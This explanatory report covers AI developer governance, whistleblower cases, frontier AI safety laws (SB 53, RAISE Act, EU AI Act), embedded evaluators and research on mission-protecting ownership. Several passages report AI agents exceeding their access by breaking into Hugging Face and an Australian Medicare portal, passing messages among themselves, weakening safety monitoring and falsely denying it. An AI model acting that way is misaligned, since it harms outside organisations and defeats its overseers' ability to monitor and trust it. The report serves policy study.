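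On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on his work. The following Monday Ba dismissed Kim, shortly before Kim was due to present the work to the company's leaders. Ba told him the safety project was "not working out". The complaint alleges that Ba kept changing his explanation afterwards, and that xAI acted partly to stop Kim's shares from vesting. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the claims.

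Kim's complaint says that Musk wanted proper safety tests and that Ba ignored him. On the night he was dismissed, Kim wrote to Musk to ask for his job back and got no answer. One founder controlled the company, and it had no independent committee or trustee Kim could turn to next.

SB 53 was not yet in force, so Kim has to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking another law. His lawyers cite a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to people known to be planning violence, a state policy against discrimination by AI, and consumer law. Under SB 53, his warnings about biological weapons might have been protected without any of these, but his findings on racial bias would not have been.

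OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 had just taken effect, but its definition of a catastrophic risk does not cover a chatbot that harms children one at a time. To claim protection for her warnings, she would probably need to show that she thought the launch was illegal.

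SB 53 also applied when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October. Their work probably made them covered employees, but the law would help them only if they had made a protected report and the report contributed to their dismissal.

### Do employees restrain managers or defend them?

Employees with shares gain when their company grows, so they may side with managers against a cautious board. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's 2019 statement that all its employees had signed agreements accepting that its charter came before their financial stake. In 2023, with a share sale pending, hundreds of employees signed the letter backing Altman against directors who had a duty to the mission. Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice when they vote their Class E shares.

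The 2023 letter also threatened a mass resignation, whereas the later ones only made requests. Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, but no company has made a comparable offer to employees who want to slow AI development.

Financial interest does not always lead employees to side with management. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposed military terms that could have brought their companies more business. A serious accident could also make an employee's shares worthless. But the people most worried about safety are often the first to leave, and each departure makes the remaining staff more likely to agree with management. Kim's complaint alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after his dismissal.

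A board that wants to halt a profitable model therefore can't count on staff support. Employees are more dependable as a source of information, because one person can report a danger to directors or an attorney general even if every colleague disagrees. Stronger protection for that person would probably do more for safety than another letter signed by a thousand employees. A stock-market listing may also help, since employees with vested shares can eventually sell them on the open market without needing the company's goodwill.

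## Reporting laws and outside assessors

California and the European Union now require leading AI developers to publish safety rules, report on new models and tell officials about serious incidents. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Under these laws, officials should not have to depend on an employee coming forward. But California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and it largely lets developers write the safety rules they must follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let independent experts work inside the companies, on terms that give each company some control over what the experts publish.

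### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the framework must cover outside assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased models and incident handling. Before releasing a new model, a developer must also publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

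*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, which officials can check. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, is a former Anthropic trustee and now works for the company.

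Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state cannot systematically verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law produces "disclosure of intentions". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California enacted two further laws in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI. These laws may increase the supply of qualified auditors, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one.

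New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators revised it in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The act gives developers much less time than SB 53 does to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a similar bill.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to comply. Signatories agree to adopt a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act. Amendments in 2026 delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not those for general-purpose models.

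| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The EU's AI Office |
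| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The California figures come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU's penalties are much larger for a big company, since a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million. As of early December 2026, no known penalty has been imposed under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

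### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

Under SB 53, developers have to report only "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and tampering with or stealing a model if somebody is hurt. A fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

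According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the state said it did not meet the threshold for a report. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required audits. An auditor might have noticed how poorly OpenAI had isolated its tests.

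The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It is uncertain whether the deadline applies to a research model that OpenAI never put on the market.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company was the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It now wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no such amendment is known to have passed.

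OpenAI's proposal would have covered the break-in, but perhaps not the warning signs. Agents left each other messages in May, before they had entered anyone else's systems, and the research cluster they later took over belonged to OpenAI.

The deadline matters as well as the definition. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the messages that one OpenAI team noticed in late May had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. If the period had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already on Hugging Face's servers. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June.

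Even a prompt report might have given officials little information. Counsel Stack reproduces the required contents: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can share a report with the governor, legislators and federal officials. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, which must begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

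### Nineteen incidents, months later

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents voluntarily. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most were from May or June, so the public learned of many of them three to five months after they happened. The list showed that the break-in was one of a series, which makes it harder to blame on a single unlucky test.

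Some victims also found out late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Breached organisations need to know much sooner than the public does, because they may have to change passwords or warn people whose data an agent has read. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

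The published list was also incomplete by one measure, because OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and some losses of control may have been trivial.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. This case comes closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agent misled its developer about monitoring. OpenAI could argue that the incident did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Since reports to the state are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

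### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, classed it as "High" in cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating, which means that a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

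The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken its own framework, which SB 53 required it to follow.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and internal experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group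 Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking differently from its uncertainty about autonomy. It assumed the model had a dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule one out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it relied on indirect evidence that the ability was absent. This difference may have been reasonable if the model did clearly worse on the autonomy tests than on the hacking tests. But OpenAI wrote the framework, chose the tests and decided what the framework meant.

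In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding on the allegation is known as of early December. Until a court rules on such a case, developers will not know whether they can rely on an ambiguity in their own rules.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than four months after this dispute. It designated this document as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework required by the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 remains in effect as company policy. The table draws on the new document and on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two.

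| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI stops further development if a model reaches a Critical level of ability | OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but makes no explicit promise to stop developing it |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
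| Internal use | Covers models that OpenAI uses internally | Covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Manipulation of people | Not a risk category since April 2025 | Included, but with an "exploratory" approach |

The new framework is weaker in the first three rows and broader in the last. Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics had objected when OpenAI dropped manipulation from the older document.

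The row on internal use matters most for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. A research model undergoing tests is neither a public product nor clearly in internal use, so OpenAI could have exposed other organisations to it without breaking the new framework. OpenAI's wording resembles SB 53's, which requires a framework to address internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The law requires developers to cover certain subjects but does not specify how strict their frameworks must be.

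Company lawyers oversee changes to the new framework. OpenAI presents the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee with important changes "for oversight" and publishes its reasons for them within 30 days. The framework does not mention needing the committee's approval, though the committee could perhaps insist on it under its separate contract with the company.

### How a legal duty can reward weaker promises

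Suppose Tern Labs, the hypothetical developer, promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release, while a competitor promises only that it may consult outsiders. Both then rush out a model without outside testing. Tern has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million, while the competitor has complied with the law. Tern's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the competitor's wording next time.

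A larger penalty would make Tern more likely to keep its promises but less willing to make them. To avoid this problem, the law would need to set a minimum for both companies, such as outside testing of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's existing minimum as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

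OpenAI (2026) gives other reasons for having two documents. The new framework explains how the company meets legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing such risks, may define catastrophe differently, and does not depend on how much computing a model used in training. This case for keeping the documents separate is plausible, because a company that could be fined whenever an experimental safety measure failed to work as described would try fewer such measures.

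Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and expresses doubt that OpenAI remains committed to the stricter promises the framework left out. OpenAI's conduct since May has been mixed. The August pause in training and the agreements with outside assessors went beyond what the new framework requires. But as of September, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework in 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year.

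OpenAI can now depart from its stricter promises without directly violating its official SB 53 framework, though it would still run some risk under general consumer law, as California's lawsuit shows.

### What a stock-market prospectus adds

Securities law makes companies disclose things that AI safety laws do not cover. A prospectus must describe who controls the company, its dealings with insiders, its important lawsuits and the main risks to its business, and it must include audited accounts. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed how many votes its founders have and how much the company has promised to spend on computing. SpaceX's filings reported that Grok had modes with weaker safety filters.

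A listed company must publish regular reports. It must also disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. That rule fits poorly when an AI developer's agents attack somebody else, because the damage is in the victim's systems.

Disclosing only what is material to investors leaves out much that matters for safety. An incident that caused $1 billion of damage would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would equal less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its offer price. It might still be material if it led to lawsuits or new restrictions. A near miss, such as agents escaping a test without causing harm, could be the most useful warning for a regulator but of little interest to shareholders.

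Prospectuses also describe many dangers as things that "may" happen, which can expose companies to lawsuits if those dangers have already materialised. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because its filings had treated privacy failures as a future risk after staff had found a serious flaw in the Google+ social network. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned of possible losses of control without mentioning that dozens had already happened.

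OpenAI has so far filed only a confidential draft of its prospectus. It must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm before then that the Foundation will keep its power over the company's directors and that the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing. The prospectus would have to explain who elects the board. OpenAI might also have to file the committee's contract, which would finally show what the committee can block. It would not have to disclose how often managers had consulted the committee.

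### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to be embedded in a company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

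Anthropic was the first to announce such an arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also offer employee-level access. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

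| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
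| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions, and no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

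OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. The nonprofit Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their written reasoning and selected tests. It must ask OpenAI for anything more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from many safety researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's promise.

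Redactions are easier to defend than the ban on discussing internal models, because a published report could reveal trade secrets or help somebody attack a system. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research describe publicly how the restrictions limited its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has the same right, but it cannot publish results about an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

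Assessors also can't easily publish what employees tell them. Apollo can use this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. A worried engineer could still point Apollo to the right records, which might be enough.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, particularly if the company plans to release a model in the meantime.

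### Payment and the right to leave

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. METR does not accept payment for its assessments either, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could achieve more by staying independent.

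An unpaid assessor can still depend on a developer. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the details are not final. OpenAI will probably have seen Transluce's first report before it settles them, so Transluce has some reason to avoid offending the company.

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to have embedded assessors. OpenAI has fixed-period agreements with Apollo and Transluce, which it can decline to renew. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their powers, because METR is at Anthropic by the company's agreement, while a bank cannot send its examiners away and its regulator can order it to change its conduct.

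### What the assessors have found so far

As of early December, the new arrangements had produced no known public findings. Apollo's four months will end around March 2027, and Transluce was due to start in early December. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect. Developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then decided which non-public information METR could include in its public report.

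At OpenAI, the private findings may matter more than the published ones, because they give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a source of information other than managers. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can bring it concerns directly about access or OpenAI's redactions. If an assessor had been reading agents' messages in June 2026, it could have told people who probably had the power to stop the test, though it could not have stopped the test on its own.

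## Research on whether ownership structure changes company conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual ownership structures so that they would behave differently from ordinary companies. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, because few AI developers have such structures and all of them are young. Studies of older industries offer more evidence. In Denmark, for example, companies owned by charitable foundations last longer and change managers less often than others. But these studies rarely test whether an owner will give up a large profit to protect outsiders, which is the question that matters most in AI.

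### Three AI developers compared

In November 2026 Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, published a comparison of the structures and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute. Google belongs to an ordinary corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have structures meant to protect their missions. OpenAI has also changed its legal form twice. If structure affects conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic should act differently from Google, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed when its legal form did.

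Lévesque instead finds that all three favour financial interests, largely because they need so much capital. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. An abstract of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), predicts that stock-market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. It also suggests that listings give campaigners two new ways to apply pressure, through shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies. Disclosure looks more promising, since outside shareholders at Anthropic can't win a general vote while the founders agree.

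Three companies are too few to settle the question. Even if structure made no difference, Google would have a one-in-three chance of being the least cautious of the three. Founders who worry about AI are also more likely to choose an unusual structure, so any extra caution at their companies might come from the founders rather than the structure. OpenAI's changes of form are not a clean test either, because its products, competitors and costs changed at the same time.

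Outsiders may also be unable to see a check working. Managers may never propose a release they expect a safety committee to reject. The public learned of the delays at OpenAI only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic fits poorly with Lévesque's conclusion, because Anthropic kept its limits on military use at the risk of losing business. The contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but the company also risked losing other government customers. OpenAI, another PBC whose directors are appointed by an outside body, made its own agreement with the department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why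 AI Company Design Matters* suggests that structure may explain such differences, because OpenAI's restructuring left it freer to pursue profit. The beliefs of the two companies' managers could explain them just as well.

### Why companies drift from mission to profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that this can happen even if shareholders care about society.

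Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to scrap its expensive safety rules offers $110. One shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the resulting harm if the decision were hers alone. But she thinks her shares have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the takeover, so she weighs 3 cents of harm against a $10 gain and sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins, although every shareholder would have preferred to stop the takeover. Directors who want to keep their jobs may scrap the rules themselves before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

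The suggested remedies are commitments in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of them. At Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, no bidder can now buy control without the founders' consent, so drift through a takeover is largely ruled out.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the AI companies defended themselves against shareholders when the greater threat came from employees and suppliers who own equity. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in November 2023. A share sale completed the following February valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman had told an interviewer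 that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

The chapter presents its account of the 2023 crisis as partly speculative, and one crisis is weak evidence for a general theory. Employees have also pressed for caution. But the theory fits AI developers better than the original version does, because few other companies depend so heavily on scarce staff and on suppliers who are also investors.

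A change in the wording of a mission statement may be an early sign that a company is drifting from its mission. In an article for The Fletcher School, Alnoor Ebrahim notes that OpenAI removed its commitment to safety from its mission statement, along with its promise to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. He thinks this signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The restructuring agreements suggest otherwise, because they forbid the company's directors to consider shareholders' profits in safety decisions.

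### Do outside guardians have the power and knowledge they need?

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that public policy should encourage such structures only if they change important decisions and their safety benefits to society outweigh the lost innovation. Weiss doubts that the structures OpenAI and Anthropic pioneered meet either condition.

One of his objections is that formal votes are only part of control. Someone who supplies money, computing or essential knowledge can pressure even a public-spirited director if refusing would cause the company to fail. Another is that a director without conflicts of interest can still make bad decisions. Outside directors usually know less than the founders about the product, so they may miss a danger that a well-intentioned insider would notice. This objection applies to OpenAI's outside directors before the 2023 crisis,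 but the remedy may be better information rather than fewer outsiders.

Weiss also thinks that caps on investors' profits can backfire. For example, an investor's return might be capped at $100. An immediate release would return $90 for certain. Without the cap, a delay to make the product safer would have an even chance of returning $300 or $20, an average of $160. The cap cuts the $300 to $100 and the average to $60, so the investor prefers the immediate release. OpenAI's caps were so high that this effect was probably small in its early years. Caps also have little influence on a technology company that invests for early access to a model or to sell more cloud services.

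His claim about cost is less convincing for the leading developers. Anthropic's trust did not deter investors from its listing. But OpenAI gave up its profit caps while seeking more capital, and a smaller company might find it much harder to raise money on unusual terms.

Weiss concludes that officials should examine who holds power at each company before they defend or require a particular legal form. Law professors Fan and Nguyen would instead change corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. That would stop a developer from abolishing its committee to please investors, though the committee's directors would still need independent information. Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, thinks corporate governance can help only during a transition. According to Board Agenda (2023), he believes it cannot replace government control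 of catastrophic risks in the long term.

### When mission guardians do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people who choose their own successors and can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered the licensee's sales inconsistent with the mission. Several American states sold investments in Unilever, customers organised counterboycotts, and the directors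 and Unilever went to court. The directors' decision ultimately led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever lost billions in market value and its chief executive resigned. The dispute was probably only part of the reason, since Unilever had also upset investors with a failed £50 billion bid for a consumer-health business. They describe OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a second such case, because the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake and may have made OpenAI less safe, since cautious researchers later left.

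They have a point about the risks of a badly planned intervention, but OpenAI would have been no safer if its directors had lacked the power to intervene. Two failures also can't show how often guardians succeed, because a successful objection may stay private, as the disputes at Ben & Jerry's did for two decades.

Fried and Reiter expected Anthropic to avoid such a crisis because of what they call a "kill switch", the power of a large majority of shareholders to abolish the trust. They wrote this in May 2026, before the listing apparently gave that power to the founders and employees together. The trustees now have more to fear from managers than from investors. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He told Fortune (2026) that people should judge a governance structure over decades, not by the directors currently in office. That is sensible advice for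 a permanent institution, but a developer may make its most dangerous decisions within a few years.

### Companies owned by foundations

The best case for mission-protecting structures comes from northern Europe, where charitable foundations have long controlled large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation, founded in 1876, controls the brewer Carlsberg. Each holds a majority of the votes in its company but less than half of the shares, and outside investors own the rest. Scholars call such owners industrial foundations.

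*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. It reports that the foundation-owned companies had more stable owners, replaced managers less often and borrowed less. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) reports a fivefold difference in lifespan.

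This stability does not seem to cost much money. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2020) finds that foundation-owned companies have similar financial results to other private companies, and argues that regulators should encourage such ownership. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country study in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance measures. Such scores partly reward good policies and reporting, so they may overstate the difference in conduct.

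None of these comparisons proves that foundations cause the good results. A founder is more likely to leave a thriving company to a foundation than a failing one, so foundation-owned companies would survive longer even if the foundations did nothing. Foundations also funded some of the research. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed grants from nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Carlsberg Foundation has funded another project, *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. This funding doesn't invalidate the findings, but research with other funding would be more persuasive.

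The Danish evidence does show that a charity can control a successful company for generations, which is encouraging for the OpenAI Foundation. Danish law helps, because a foundation generally needs official permission to change its charter. But California's attorney general only receives notice of major changes at OpenAI and must go to court to stop them.

The need for capital is a serious difference. A company that borrows little and grows from its own profits can have a patient owner, but leading AI developers have to raise or commit huge sums years before they earn them. Until 2007, the charter of Carlsberg's foundation required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. The foundation then lowered this minimum to 25%, which allowed the brewer to issue shares for a large acquisition, but kept the requirement to hold 51% of the votes. OpenAI likewise separated control from ownership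 so that it could raise money.

Foundation owners can also act quickly. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation that controls it, and shareholders elected a new board less than four weeks later. But the foundation wanted faster change because the company was falling behind Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, not because it wanted to hold back a dangerous product. Industrial foundations usually depend on dividends from their companies and often have a duty to support the business. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar interest in growth, but Anthropic's trust does not.

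### The Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania's attorney general

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania, a charity that supports a school for children from poor families, held about 77% of the votes at Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they might give up control by selling the company, so that the school's money would not depend so heavily on one business.

Residents and employees protested, fearing job losses in the town of Hershey. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale and won a preliminary injunction in early September, about six weeks after the announcement. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the plan.

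Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the financial effects in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). Their event study compared how Hershey's share price moved after news about the sale with how they would have expected it to move given the rest of the market. News of the possible sale raised the price by more than 25% beyond what they expected, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They concluded that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Those figures leave out the jobs and local businesses that Fisher wanted to protect, but he was supposed to protect the charity, whose beneficiaries were the children.

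An attorney general can therefore stop a charity from selling a company even when the sale would make the charity richer. If the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up its Class N stock, California would have a much stronger argument than Pennsylvania had, because control of the company is part of how the Foundation pursues its mission. An attorney general might also intervene for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping OpenAI's jobs in California.

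The case is a poor guide to everyday decisions about AI. Fisher had time to prepare because the trustees announced their plan publicly and a sale takes months, whereas an AI developer can restart a risky test in two days without telling anyone.

### Do benefit corporations publish their reports?

Many American states require benefit corporations to publish an annual report on their social performance. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten companies in an early sample had complied. Many of the companies were small and new, and some owners may not have known about the requirement, but the states had also not assigned any official to enforce it.

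Leading AI developers attract far more attention than those companies, so people would be more likely to notice if they ignored a deadline, but OpenAI Group's first annual report still appears to be overdue. Missing reports are easy to count, but a report published on time can still omit whatever embarrassed the company. An annual report also comes too late to influence a release that managers decide on within days.

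### Companies with unequal votes

Share structures that give founders extra votes have become more common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's finding that, among technology companies listed since 1980, those with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points.

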